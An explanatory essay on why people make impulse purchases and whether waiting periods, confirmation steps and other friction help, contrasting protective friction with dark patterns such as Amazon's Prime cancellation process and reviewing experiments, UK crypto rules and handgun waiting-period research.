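A day's wait prevents this purchase, but an hour's wait is too short. The day's wait still allows sound purchases. If the hammock had a lasting value of 55, it would still seem worth 57.5 after a day, and the person would buy it. Supporters of waiting periods usually have this case in mind, but a single well-timed retargeted advertisement undoes the effect of the wait. The timing matters because the apparent value drops below 50 again about an hour after the advertisement, but a seller who knows when the waiting period ends can easily arrange it.

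Some hot states also recur. Hunger returns every afternoon, and a person who shops when tired and bored at eleven at night may be just as tired and bored at the same time the next night. For these buyers, a 12-hour wait may work better than a 24-hour one.

Loewenstein and colleagues also show why repeated exposure matters. In their model a durable good lasts $D$ days and has an average value of $\bar{\mu}$ per day, but on the day the person considers buying it, it feels worth $\mu_1$ per day. At a price of $P$, the purchase seems to be worth

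$$D\bar{\mu} + \alpha D(\mu_1 - \bar{\mu}) - P$$

The first row for the hammock fits this if the hammock lasts 100 days, is worth 0.3 on an average day and 1.3 today, and α is 0.4, since 30 + 0.4 × 100 × 1 = 70. A person with one chance to buy is as likely to miss something good in a low mood as to buy something bad in a high one. With many chances, people tend to buy too much, because they can still buy the next day if they wrongly decline, but can't undo a bad purchase as easily.

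Suppose someone feels excited enough to buy an item on one day in 20, and that their moods on different days are unrelated. If they see the item every day for 30 days, the chance that they buy it is 79%. If they have to confirm the purchase the next day, they need to feel excited two days in a row, and the chance drops to about 7%. A recommender that keeps showing an item gives people many chances to buy it on impulse, so a next-day confirmation should help more in a feed than in a shop that people visit once a year.

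Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that projection bias explains unwise purchases of durable goods better than present bias does, and that present bias better explains eating too many potato chips. They give one-click shopping as an example of how sellers can profit from hot states, and interpret cooling-off laws as a defence against them. People seem partly aware of the problem, since they have rules such as never shopping on an empty stomach. But experience may not help much. In an experiment by Van Boven, Loewenstein and Dunning, buyers learned over five rounds to better predict how much sellers valued an object, but mispredicted again when the researchers replaced it with a different one.

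A wait that someone else imposes may also reduce desire less than a wait people choose. Mead and Patrick found that people who told themselves they could have a treat "some other time" wanted it less and ate less of it over the following week. This happened when the researchers led people to postpone the treat, but not when they simply made them wait. Their explanation is that people who put something off infer that they must not want it very much. Shoppers who wait because the law requires it have no reason to infer this.

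### Inattention and effort

Some impulse purchases happen because the buyer has overlooked something, without any temptation or excitement. Suppose a jacket costs 50 and would be worth 60 to someone who didn't have one, but only 30 to this buyer, who has forgotten about a similar jacket in the wardrobe. A confirmation step that mentions last year's order would prevent the purchase in seconds, while a day's wait would prevent it only if the buyer happened to see the old jacket. When inattention is the cause, what people learn from a step matters more than how long it takes, and an "Are you sure?" box gives them no new information.

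*Search predicts and changes patience in intertemporal choice* (2017) supports this account, because it reports that people became more patient without any delay before they chose. The researchers unobtrusively led some participants to compare the options with each other, and others to consider each option as a whole. Those who compared were considerably more willing to wait for a larger reward, and made patient choices faster. Most participants said the manipulation hadn't affected them.

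Steps also take effort, which deters people whether or not they are making a mistake. Suppose that retyping a card number is a nuisance equivalent to losing 4.5. The game player, for whom the extra lives seem to be worth +5, still buys them. Someone without present bias who values a book at 54 and could have it for 50 gives up and misses a real gain of 4. If the nuisance rises to 6, it stops both of them, but not the person looking at the hammock, for whom the purchase seems to be worth +20. Effort therefore stops the purchases people want least at that moment, and these can be sound purchases while mistaken ones go through.

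Small nuisances deter purchases most when the benefits are delayed. Suppose a smoke alarm has a net benefit of 10, all of it in the future, and filling in the order form takes effort worth 3 on the day it is done. To a person with a β of 0.7, ordering today is worth 0.7 × 10 − 3 = 4, and ordering tomorrow is worth 0.7 × (10 − 3) = 4.9. If one more day without an alarm seems harmless, they put it off until tomorrow, when they face the same choice. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that naive people can go on procrastinating like this, always expecting to act next time. A step that protects people from buying extra lives in a game may therefore stop them from ever buying a smoke alarm.

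### Laboratory tests of waiting before choosing

Several experiments have tested whether people choose differently after a wait. The most informative are in *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2022), because the design separates the wait from other things that come with it. The 122 participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and earned $20 for a session of about three hours. They counted the zeros in tables of zeros and ones, which took about a minute per table.

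Participants divided the tables between two one-hour work periods. Doing all the work in the first period meant 40 tables, while leaving it all to the second meant 60, 50, 45 or 40, depending on the version of the choice. The periods had a fixed length, so nobody could finish the study sooner by working early. Like an impulse purchase, postponing the work gave people something pleasant now (free time) and usually a larger burden later (more tables).

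| Group | When they learned the options | When they chose | Average tables in the first work period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Just before work | Just before work | 30.4 |
| Waiting period | An hour before work | Just before work | 35.4 |
| Commitment | An hour before work | An hour before work | 31.6 |
| Delay control | Just before work, after an hour's wait | Just before work | 29.1 |

People who learned the options and then waited an hour did 17% more tables in the first period than people who chose immediately. The share of choices that put all the work first rose from 46% to 73%. The wait alone didn't have this effect. People who waited an hour without knowing what they would have to decide did no more early work than people who chose immediately.

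Present bias doesn't explain the result either. Under present bias, people who wait and then choose should act like people who choose at once, and people who commit an hour ahead should do more early work than both. But the commitment group did only slightly more early work than the immediate group, a difference that could be due to chance, and significantly less than the waiting group. There was some present bias in the data, with an estimated β of 0.91, but having no time to think about the choice reduced the weight people gave to the later period by a further factor of 0.84.

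Imas and colleagues suggest that people have only a vague sense of future costs until they imagine them in some detail, and that waiting gives them time to do this. A cost of 50 might feel like 30 at first and like 45 after an hour's thought. If the reward is 40, that turns an apparent gain of 10 into a loss of 5. The effect seems specific to the choice people have been thinking about. In a second study, with 72 people in a laboratory where staff banned phones and conversation, the wait increased early work by 14%, but people who waited did no better on trick questions that reward careful thinking.

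The third study took place in a small grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The researchers gave 258 customers a coupon for one bag of flour, which gained another bag for each day they kept it, up to five bags. Of the customers who could use the coupon at once, 25% redeemed it for a single bag on the first possible day, compared with 9% of those who had to wait a day before the same schedule began. But the first group was already in the shop and had to trust that the coupon would still be good the next day, so the wait wasn't the only difference between the groups. Among customers who didn't redeem on the first possible day, those who had been made to wait redeemed 0.73 days sooner than the others. Most of them took four bags, while more people in the other group waited for five. The wait made the most impatient choice less common, but it didn't make people more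 patient throughout.

Two other studies found similar effects. In *Temptation over time*, DeJarnette (2020) had people choose between a banana and chocolate, and those who knew about the choice in advance were 28% more likely to pick the banana. In *When waiting to choose increases patience*, Dai and Fishbach (2013) found that people chose more patiently when told about a decision a month ahead. But as Imas and colleagues point out, people may also talk to others or learn something relevant over a month.

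None of this shows that a waiting period would stop someone from buying a jacket. The main experiments involved about 30 people per group, a dull task, and a choice in which anyone who thought for a minute could see that 40 tables are fewer than 60. The participants saw no advertising for free time while they waited. Imas and colleagues say they don't know how long a wait needs to be, whether people need a prompt to think, or whether the effect wears off with repeated use.

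### How to tell the explanations apart

A shop could test the explanations by randomly assigning customers to different versions of the same sale. The explanations make the following predictions, compared with an ordinary checkout:

| Cause of the purchase | Wait a day, then decide | Decide now, receive it a day later | Confirm immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | No change | Fewer purchases | Fewer only if the step is enough of a nuisance |
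| Hot state that fades | Fewer, unless something revives the excitement | Little change | Little change |
| Inattention | Fewer if the buyer looks again | Little change | Fewer if the step shows what the buyer missed |
| Too little thought | Fewer | Little change | Little change |

The first two columns are the most useful, because present bias and hot states have opposite effects there. The test would need to use something people can normally enjoy at once, such as a film or a game, because a parcel arrives later anyway.

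Even if later delivery reduces sales, that wouldn't prove that present bias was the cause. People may also doubt that a later reward will arrive, or expect more trouble in getting it. Experimenters can remove these differences by moving all the options into the future, which *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) recommends as a way to separate temptation from uncertainty. But O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that this also removes present bias, which concerns only the present. Varying the delay would help, because under present bias sales should drop sharply once the reward is no longer immediate and then barely change as the delay grows, whereas doubts about delivery should grow with each extra day.

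Projection bias differs from present bias in that it can also make people buy too little. A person who has just eaten buys too little food for the week, and a person who shops for blankets in July may buy too few. Present bias never makes anyone buy too little of an immediate treat. If customers who saw an item in a dull mood later wished they had bought it, and customers who saw it in an excited mood later wished they hadn't, projection bias would be the more likely cause.

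A shop could test whether a one-day wait changes customers' minds or just adds effort by running two versions of it. In one version the order lapses unless the customer comes back to confirm it, and in the other it goes through unless they cancel. If sales fall only in the first version, customers probably forgot to confirm or couldn't be bothered. If many customers cancel in the second version, they have changed their minds.

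## Protective friction and dark patterns

A shop has little reason to add a pause before a purchase, because it will usually sell less, but it has a good reason to add one before a cancellation. Both pauses work because extra steps take effort and people put off small tasks whose benefits come later. A rule against extra steps would therefore remove useful ones, while a general defence of friction would also justify making it hard to cancel.

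### Dark patterns and sludge

Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for tricks that make people buy or sign up for things they did not mean to (Mathur et al., *Dark Patterns at Scale*, 2019). A dark pattern steers people towards a choice that benefits the provider and that they would not have made without it. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because nobody can observe what a particular customer would have done on a neutral page. Researchers instead show people different versions at random and compare the groups. Such an experiment can show that, for example, 15 in every 100 people joined because of the design, but it cannot identify those people.

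*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines dark patterns narrowly, as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse or manipulate users. The designers' knowledge matters in court, where internal emails can prove it. It matters less to a customer who can't find the cancel button, because a confusing layout traps people whether or not its designers knew it would.

Whether friction is sludge depends only on its effect on the person, not on whether the provider gains. A badly designed form for claiming a school-meals grant is sludge even though the council makes no money from it. A shop's pre-ticked box for extra insurance is a dark pattern without friction, because it removes a step. A long cancellation process is both sludge and a dark pattern.

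Colin Gray and colleagues sorted dark patterns into five strategies, which Lu et al. (2023), in *From Awareness to Action*, list as nagging, obstruction, sneaking, interface interference and forced action. Nagging and obstruction use the same means as protective friction:

| Means | To protect the customer | To hold on to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra step | Retyping a card number before buying | Clicking through several pages before cancelling |
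| Delay | An overnight hold on an order | A long telephone queue to close an account |
| Prompt | A reminder that last year's order included a similar jacket | An offer that reappears each time the customer declines it |

### Five tests

Brenncke (2023) points out in *Regulating Dark Patterns* that many dark patterns fall in a grey zone between legitimate persuasion and outright deception or coercion. Five questions help to sort these cases, although their answers sometimes conflict.

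A step that reduces the provider's sales is unlikely to be a dark pattern. One that earns the provider money deserves suspicion, but that alone doesn't make it a dark pattern, since a useful product reminder can benefit both the provider and the user.

**Does the provider openly explain the step?** A shop can tell customers that it holds orders overnight so that they can reconsider, and the delay will still work. It could hardly tell them that it made a link grey so that they would miss it, because that would draw their attention to the link.

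A design raises concern when leaving takes more effort than joining, or can be done only through a different channel. The two need not be equally easy, because a next-day confirmation deliberately makes buying harder than not buying.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the nudge, required a nudge to be "easy and cheap to avoid" (quoted in Lechevalier, 2024, *Towards an Empowerment-Based Regulation of Dark Patterns*). Many waiting periods fail this test by design, because a buyer in a heated emotional state would skip an optional wait. A limit that people set for themselves, and can lift only a day later, comes closer to passing.

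Whether a delay is justified depends partly on the harm it prevents. Suppose a five-second step delays 1,000 buyers and prevents ten purchases they would have regretted. The buyers together lose about 83 minutes, or roughly eight minutes for each purchase prevented. That is worthwhile if the purchases cost £200 each, but not if they cost £1.

### Amazon Prime: easy to join, hard to leave

If the FTC's account in court is accurate, Amazon's Prime subscription fails all five tests. The *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes how customers could join with one or two clicks while buying something else. On a phone, a panel with a yellow button offering free two-day delivery with Prime covered the bottom half of a checkout page. Smaller text at the top gave the price, $14.99 a month after a free trial, but customers had to scroll or open the panel to learn that the subscription renewed automatically.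 Pressing the button enrolled them before they had placed their order. The next page showed an order total without the price of Prime and offered no way to remove the subscription.

Cancelling Amazon Prime took at least four pages and six clicks, with fifteen options along the way. Amazon called the process "Iliad" and used it from 2016 until about April 2023, when it changed the process under pressure from the FTC. Customers who had joined through a Fire TV device could not cancel on that device and had to use a computer or phone, or contact customer service. According to the FTC's complaint, as reported by Law & Crime, cancelling on a phone took at least eight pages and eight clicks. The FTC also alleged that executives slowed or rejected simpler versions because these would have hurt Amazon's profits.

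Cancelling Amazon Prime by mistake is too minor a problem to justify a multi-page cancellation process as protection. The customer can rejoin in a click or two, so a single confirmation page would have been enough.

Vice reported that Prime cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad, according to internal documents obtained by Insider. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. The list of benefits may also have persuaded some customers to stay. Still, the figure suggests that a few extra pages can keep a noticeable share of departing customers.

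In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and refund $1.5 billion to customers, who numbered 35 million by the FTC's estimate. Amazon must now provide a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the price and renewal terms before it collects payment details, and let customers cancel through the same channel they used to join. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, apart from a few stated in the FTC's *Stipulated Final Order* (2025). A week before the settlement, however, the judge had found that Amazon broke a federal law on online subscriptions by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all the terms. Amazon said the settlement only required it to keep its existing sign-up and cancellation processes, according to Sally Ho of the Associated Press.

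The refund rules show how a regulator can compensate customers without knowing which ones the design misled. Customers who joined through one of the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12 months got their fees back automatically, up to $51. Those who used up to ten could file a claim. Low use is a reasonable sign that someone didn't want the subscription, though it misses people who joined by accident and then used the free delivery often.

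### Four harder cases

A cancellation page that asks "Are you sure?" can help customers. A cloud storage company, for example, ought to warn them that cancelling will delete their photos. The page is harder to justify if it only lists the benefits of staying, and harder still if another page follows with a discount. The Amazon order defines any attempt to keep a customer as a "save offer", and customers who accidentally accepted one while trying to cancel can claim a refund. The order does not ban save offers outright, but it requires a cancellation process that is not difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming. One page with an equally prominent "Cancel now" button would probably comply, but a series of them would not.

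In experiments on privacy choices, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues found that repeatedly pestering people to agree works even without any other dark pattern (*Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, 2025).

A bank's scam warning is easier to justify. The customer and the bank both want to stop a fraudulent transfer, the bank can say openly why it is asking, and the money may be impossible to recover. These stakes could justify delaying a large payment to a new recipient for hours, but not showing a warning every time someone pays the same landlord, because repeated warnings teach people to click past them. If the bank uses the warning mainly to refuse refunds because the customer "was warned", it gains at the customer's expense and has little reason to write a warning that people will understand.

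Cookie banners show how protective friction can become a dark pattern. European law requires websites to ask visitors before tracking them, which adds a step for the visitors' benefit. Many sites then let visitors accept with one click but made them go through several screens to refuse, a design that Jotwell describes as intentionally frustrating. Sites control the design of the banner and profit when visitors accept tracking.

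Even a fair consent banner may take more of people's time than it is worth. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomly varied the cookie banners people saw as they browsed the web. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even without manipulative design, and putting an option behind an extra click pushed many of them towards whatever was easier to reach. The researchers then used a model of people's choices to compare rules. The best banner for consumers had no dark patterns and treated no response as acceptance, but a single choice in the browser did better than asking at every site, mainly because it saved time.

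The last case is a budgeting app that tells a shopper "You have no self-control, but go ahead". The app may be meant to help the shopper and may earn nothing from the message, so it is not a dark pattern in the strict sense. But it uses the same method as one, "confirmshaming", which the FTC's complaint against Amazon, as quoted by The Dispatch, defines as emotive wording that makes people feel guilty about the option a company doesn't want them to choose. The message adds pressure but no information. "You have spent £180 on clothes this month" gives the shopper a fact to consider, and is also more likely to help someone who has lost track of their spending. A person who writes the harsher message for their own use has at least consented to it.

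### How common and how strong they are

Counts of dark patterns vary with what researchers look for. Mathur and colleagues crawled about 11,000 shopping sites and found examples such as a button for declining a discount that read "No thanks, I like paying full price". *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on European data protection law, notes that automated searches of this kind tend to undercount because they examine text and miss tricks of colour, image or sound. Wider definitions give much higher figures. Lu et al. cite a study that found at least one dark pattern in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps. A 2022 European Commission study found practices that users perceived as dark patterns on 97% of the most popular websites and apps in Europe. These figures are a poor measure of harm because they count an app with one nagging pop-up the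 same as an app that makes cancelling very difficult.

The best-known measurement of the strength of dark patterns comes from Luguri and Strahilevitz. They told participants they had been signed up for an identity-theft protection service that would be free for six months and then cost a monthly fee unless they opted out. One group saw a neutral choice, one saw mild dark patterns, and one saw aggressive ones. According to slides by Strahilevitz (2022), 11% of the neutral group accepted the service, compared with 26% of those shown mild patterns and 42% of those shown aggressive ones.

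Counting people who quit the experiment early as refusals lowers the acceptance rates to 11%, 25% and 37%. The drop is larger for the aggressive version because more people quit when shown it. The mild version was also less likely to make people angry, according to the University of Chicago Law School, where the research took place, so it may be the better choice for a company that wants to keep its customers. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction were among the patterns that worked.

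The price of the service had little effect on how many people accepted it. Luguri and Strahilevitz interpret this as a sign that design can matter more than price. Another possibility is that participants didn't expect to pay. The experiment didn't charge them, although according to *Dark Patterns*, a University of Chicago Law School article about the research, respondents believed their money was at stake.

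Interface design also affects privacy choices. The GDPR review describes experiments with more than 80,000 users in which the position of a consent notice, highlighted buttons and preselected options all had relatively large effects. Sin and colleagues found that dark patterns had substantial effects on shoppers too. These studies cover different products and patterns, so their results can't be combined into a single figure for the strength of dark patterns. However, in Kugler and colleagues' experiments, a large majority of people who saw a "Do Not Sell" option for their data used it, and a substantial minority still did so when dark patterns made it harder.

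### The mock trading site

*Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more realistic experiment, prompted by doubts about whether earlier participants expected to pay. The researchers built a working website for BeanStocks, a fictitious investment product that supposedly used algorithms to trade. Between March and May 2022, they recruited 2,500 people in the UK through Prolific, a research recruitment platform, and asked them to evaluate the site's design. Participants answered questions about themselves, such as their age, income and shopping habits, before reviewing the site.

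Once they had submitted their answers, they could open a pop-up that offered them the chance to invest, with a minimum of £10. The researchers explained that the offer was a thank-you and not part of the study. In fact it was the experiment, and they had randomly assigned each participant to one version:

- **Neutral offer:** a green "Proceed to payment" button and an equally visible red "Reject" button.
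- **False hierarchy:** the same text and buttons, but with "Reject" in pale grey.
- **Roach motel:** two screens that offered only "Proceed to payment" or "More information", followed by a page that asked for a reason before the participant could refuse.
- **Confirmshaming:** a refusal button that read "No, I don't care about securing my future and earning high returns."

A version with a trick question malfunctioned, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. Everyone who accepted the offer went to the same payment page, where they could choose an amount or cancel. The experiment ended there, before anyone had entered full card details. The researchers then revealed that neither the product nor the company existed.

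Zac et al. report the first two percentages in each row below as shares of everyone who saw that version. The last column is calculated from those two figures.

| Version | People | Clicked "Proceed to payment" | Chose an amount to invest | Share of clickers who chose an amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral offer | 443 | 48.8% | 7.9% | 16% |
| False hierarchy | 457 | 70.5% | 15.1% | 21% |
| Roach motel | 439 | 61.3% | 9.6% | 16% |
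| Confirmshaming | 451 | 55.4% | 11.3% | 20% |

All three dark patterns increased clicks. Changing the button colour was the most effective, and only this change clearly increased the number of people who chose an amount. The increase with confirmshaming was borderline, and the increase with the roach motel could easily be due to chance. Confirmshaming also increased clicks the least, which is some reason to doubt that a shaming spending reminder would achieve much more than a plain one.

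### What the payment page shows about friction

Zac and colleagues conclude that a payment step weakens dark patterns, and that people are most vulnerable when a company already has their card details. This is the most direct support for protective friction in the dark-pattern literature, but the experiment did not randomise the payment step. Every participant who accepted saw the payment page, so the experiment can't show how many would have bought with one click.

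The fall from 48.8% to 7.9% in the neutral group probably overstates the effect of friction, because clicking "Proceed to payment" cost nothing and committed nobody. Some people probably clicked out of curiosity and would not have done so if the click had charged their card. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the payment page, which took effort, made people choose a sum of money, and gave them a second chance to refuse.

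Whether the payment page weakened the dark patterns also depends on the measure. The false hierarchy increased clicks by 21.7 percentage points and payment choices by 7.2 points, so its absolute effect shrank by two-thirds. But it multiplied clicks by 1.4 and payment choices by 1.9, so its relative effect grew. After clicking, 21% of people who had seen the grey button continued, against 16% of those who had seen the neutral offer, although a gap of this size could be due to chance. The page put off most people in every group, and there is no clear sign that it put off a larger share of people shown a dark pattern.

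The roach motel fits the researchers' conclusion better. It raised clicks by 12.5 points but payment choices by only 1.7. Some participants may have clicked "Proceed to payment" to escape the pop-up, and the payment page then offered the exit that the pop-up had hidden. This suggests that a later step helps people who agreed without meaning to, provided that step has a visible way out.

The only form of friction the researchers randomised was the roach motel, which made refusing harder. It shows that extra steps can push people towards the choice a company prefers, though part of the effect may come from giving them several chances to accept. A proper test of protective friction would randomly vary the design of the offer and whether buyers with stored cards must go through a payment page. The difference in completed purchases between buyers with and without the page would measure its effect,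 and a later survey could find out who was glad to have bought.

Zac and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The product was complex and unfamiliar, the sample came from one recruitment platform, and nobody used a phone. Some participants may also have doubted that the offer was real.

### Who is most susceptible

Income and education made no detectable difference to how well the dark patterns worked. Age made no detectable difference to payment choices, but it made some difference to clicks. Each additional year added about half a percentage point to the effect of the false hierarchy and of confirmshaming, but took about 0.4 points off the effect of the roach motel. Zac and colleagues suggest that the roach motel relies on impatience, which older people in the sample had less of.

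These results are weaker evidence of equal vulnerability than they may appear. The estimated change in the effect on clicks was close to zero for each of the six education levels, from school exams at 16 to a doctorate, but the margin of error was about four points in either direction per level. The patterns raised clicks by 14 points on average, so the data can't rule out a sizeable gap between the least and most educated participants.

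Other studies disagree about who is more vulnerable to dark patterns. Luguri and Strahilevitz found that less educated people were more vulnerable to mild and moderate dark patterns, and Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues also found less educated people more susceptible. The European Commission's study found that vulnerable consumers made more choices that contradicted their stated preferences. By contrast, Di Geronimo and colleagues found no link between the ability to spot dark patterns and age, education or employment. Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, since a person may recognise a dark pattern and still fall for it.

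The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, cites a survey in which 26% of consumers said they had accidentally signed up for a subscription. The figure was 46% both among people with mental health issues and among people receiving Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. This gap is larger than the experiments tend to find. Struggling households may notice an unwanted charge sooner, encounter more of these offers, or be more likely to sign up by accident when tired or distressed, an effect that a 20-minute online study would hardly capture. The organisation's 2024 review for the charity Citizens Advice found no studies on people with learning difficulties and only one that focused on people with disabilities.

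## Waiting periods and extra steps before a purchase

Every version of Zac and colleagues' investment site led to the same payment page, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of an added step. Other researchers have varied delays and steps directly, but most asked people to imagine a purchase. The best evidence on real waiting periods comes from American handgun laws, and only part of it applies to online shopping.

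### What shops do and what impulse buyers ask for

Moser, Schoenebeck and Resnick (2019), in *Impulse Buying*, examined the websites of 200 leading American retailers for features that might encourage unplanned purchases. The average site had 19, and five sites, including Amazon and Target, had more than 30, according to Thomas (2019), in *Online retailer tactics and impulse buying*, a University of Michigan summary. The researchers found devices that create urgency, such as a countdown clock on a discount, on 69% of the sites, and signs of scarcity, such as a low-stock warning, on 67%. Shoppers usually can't check whether such claims are true. But the researchers also counted features that help people choose, such as customer ratings and photographs that shoppers can zoom in on, so not every feature in the totals is a trick.

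The researchers also surveyed 151 people who often bought things online on impulse. Many wanted tools that would make them think, delay the purchase or make checkout take more effort. Some suggested showing the price as "3 hours of work" or "8 Chipotle burritos". Most did not want a tool that required another person's approval or posted the purchase on social media.

Survey answers are a weak guide to what people will leave switched on late at night. The researchers also chose respondents who bought on impulse, so other shoppers may not want a delay. Still, some of the people with the most to gain from a delay say they would accept one, as long as it doesn't shame them. They can't easily get one, because the shops control the checkout.

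### Pauses and tasks in imaginary shops

Sin, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Dark patterns in online shopping*, compared three ways of interrupting a purchase in two experiments on Mechanical Turk. Both experiments measured the urge to buy on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers often measure the urge because people are reluctant to admit to impulse buying and the behaviour is hard to observe.

The first experiment tested sales messages without any interruption. About 1,200 people looked at a page for red yeast rice, a cholesterol supplement that Sin and colleagues chose because few people would already have an opinion of it. The average urge to buy was 3.78 among people who saw no sales message, and between 4.22 and 4.38 among those who saw a warning that only five were left, a claim of high demand or a positive review. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

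In the second experiment, nearly 2,000 people picked the item they most wanted from ten Amazon best-sellers, such as a blender and a laptop backpack. They then saw one of four sales messages or none, and rated their urge to buy. Next, some of them did one of three tasks before rating it again:

- **Postponement:** watching a two-minute video before they could continue.
- **Reflection:** listing three reasons why they should or should not buy the item.
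- **Distraction:** counting the ones in a grid of 100 ones and zeros.

The table gives the average urge after the task, next to the average for people who saw the same message but did no task. An asterisk means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Sales message | No task | Postponement | Reflection | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited time | 5.30 | 4.32* | 4.66* | 4.70* |
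| High demand | 5.27 | 4.71* | 4.55* | No clear difference |
| Positive review | 5.30 | No clear difference | 4.36* | No clear difference |
| Only five left | 5.20 | 4.80 | 4.83 | 4.63 |

Reflection reduced the urge for three of the four messages, postponement for two and distraction for one. These counts are a weak basis for ranking the tasks, because each group had only about 100 people and a gap of 0.3 between two tasks could easily be due to chance. Scores for "only five left" also fell by about half a point, just short of statistical significance.

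Sin and colleagues present the tasks as a defence against dark patterns, but in the second experiment the sales message had little effect on the urge to buy among people who did no task. The tasks also lowered the urge among people who saw no message. They seem to have reduced interest in the product generally, which would mean they discourage wanted purchases as well as manipulated ones.

All the tasks lowered people's ratings compared with their own earlier ones, and Sin and colleagues conclude that any intervention is better than none. But the people who did no task gave only one rating, so we don't know how far ratings would have dropped anyway, whether because the novelty had worn off or because participants had guessed the purpose of the study. Participants also didn't spend any money, and Sin and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks may not work on people who are spending their own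 money.

Two other sets of experiments also found that reflection reduces the desire to buy. Sin and colleagues report that Moser, in her 2020 doctoral work, found that reflection and distraction reduced both the urge and the intention to buy discounted items, while postponement gave mixed results. *Hold on, do I really need this?* describes a preregistered experiment on imagined clothing purchases with 1,123 British people aged 18 to 34. People who listed reasons not to buy wanted the garment less and said they were less likely to buy it, whether or not the task mentioned the environment. However, people who have just written down reasons not to buy a garment may feel awkward about then saying how much they want it, so real orders would be a better test.

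### A delay and a click with real money

Nochenson and Grossklags, in *I Didn't Want That! An Experiment on Interventions for Deceptive Post-Transaction Marketing*, tested delays with money that participants could keep. They built a music shop, gave each person $1.50, and required them to spend 99 cents of it on one song. After the purchase, a page that looked much like the shop offered a second copy of the same song for 50 cents. This imitated real shops that pass customers to another company's offer before they realise that the first sale is over. Anyone who accepted paid 50 cents for a song they had already bought and kept one cent.

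Some participants went straight to the offer. Others saw a message saying that an offer from a third party would follow, in one of four forms:

| What participants saw before the offer | Bought the second copy |
|---|---|
| No message | 18.7% (17 of 91) |
| Small box on the checkout page | 18.1% (15 of 83) |
| Full page that closed after 5 seconds | 16.5% (16 of 97) |
| Full page that closed after 10 seconds | 17.7% (17 of 96) |
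| Full page that stayed until they clicked "Okay" | 9.0% (9 of 100) |

The timed pages made almost no difference, while the required click halved the number of purchases. This is probably because people can look away from a page that closes by itself, but have to look at a page with a button at least long enough to find the button. This fits the inattention account, in which an extra step works by showing buyers something they have missed.

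The experiment did not test cooling off, though, because the delay came before people saw the offer, when they had no urge to buy that could fade. The result for the button is also fragile, because it depends on nine people buying where about 19 would otherwise have done so, a difference right on the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Another 46 people left the study on the offer page, and Nochenson and Grossklags excluded them from the analysis.

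Germany's "button law" applies the same idea in law by requiring the final button to state that customers are taking on an obligation to pay. Nochenson and Grossklags note that the number of subscription fraud victims in Germany has grown since the law took effect. They see this as a sign that the law is partly ineffective, but the number might have grown faster without it.

### Britain's 24-hour wait for crypto

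Few online purchases have a compulsory waiting period, but a British customer's first purchase of cryptocurrency from a firm does. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, requires the firm to wait at least 24 hours after a new customer requests an offer they can act on before showing it to them. The firm must then ask whether they want to continue or leave, and make both options equally prominent. Customers must also see a risk warning that includes their name, declare what type of investor they are and pass a test of their knowledge. Ordinary investors must promise not to put more than 10% of their net assets into high-risk investments. The rules have applied to every crypto firm since 8 January 2024 and closely follow those for other high-risk investments sold to the public.

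For *Assessing firms’ compliance with ‘back end’ cryptoasset financial promotions rules* (2024), the FCA reviewed a sample of firms. All of them imposed the 24-hour wait, but several left out the choice at the end or made one option less prominent. Some did not explain why customers had to wait, or mentioned the wait only well into the process, which the FCA said could frustrate customers.

Some firms also let customers deposit money during the wait, then charged a withdrawal fee they hadn't explained beforehand. The fee gives customers who change their minds overnight a reason to go ahead anyway, which undermines the protection the wait was meant to provide. The knowledge tests had similar flaws. In one, the correct answer was always much longer than the wrong ones.

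The FCA checked whether firms followed the rules, but did not measure how many customers left after waiting or whether those who stayed made better decisions. Only new customers have to wait, which leaves a gap. Someone who bought £50 of bitcoin last year can put in £5,000 during a price surge without waiting, as long as they stay within their declared limit.

### Handgun waiting periods

Handgun laws provide much more data. A waiting period is a compulsory delay, usually of two to seven days, between buying a handgun and receiving it. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, collected every change to these laws in the United States between 1970 and 2014. They compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change over the same years in states that did not. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%, or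 roughly 36 deaths a year in an average state.

States that adopt waiting periods may differ from other states in ways that also affect violence. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on handgun buyers from February 1994 until an instant background check replaced the wait in November 1998. The Act created waiting periods in 19 states that had not chosen them, and gun homicides there again fell by 17%. It also introduced background checks, so the researchers estimated their effect separately. Homicides by other means did not change significantly, which suggests that people who could not get a gun quickly did not kill in some other way.

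Their evidence on suicide is weaker. Gun suicides fell by 7% to 11% in the main analysis, but this finding did not hold up when Luca and colleagues allowed each state to have its own long-term trend. Later researchers have concentrated on suicide, often with county data:

| Study | Years | Outcome | Estimated effect of a delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues | 1970–2014 | Gun homicides | 17% fewer |
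| Koenig and Schindler | 2012–2013 | Homicides | 2% fewer |
| Luca and colleagues | 1970–2014 | Gun suicides | 7–11% fewer |
| Donohue, Cai and Ravi | 1987–2019 | Gun suicides, ages 21–34 | 6.1% fewer |
| Arnold and Priestley | 1991–2019 | Gun suicides | 5% fewer |
| Hadah and colleagues | 1959–2019 | Gun suicides | 12% fewer |

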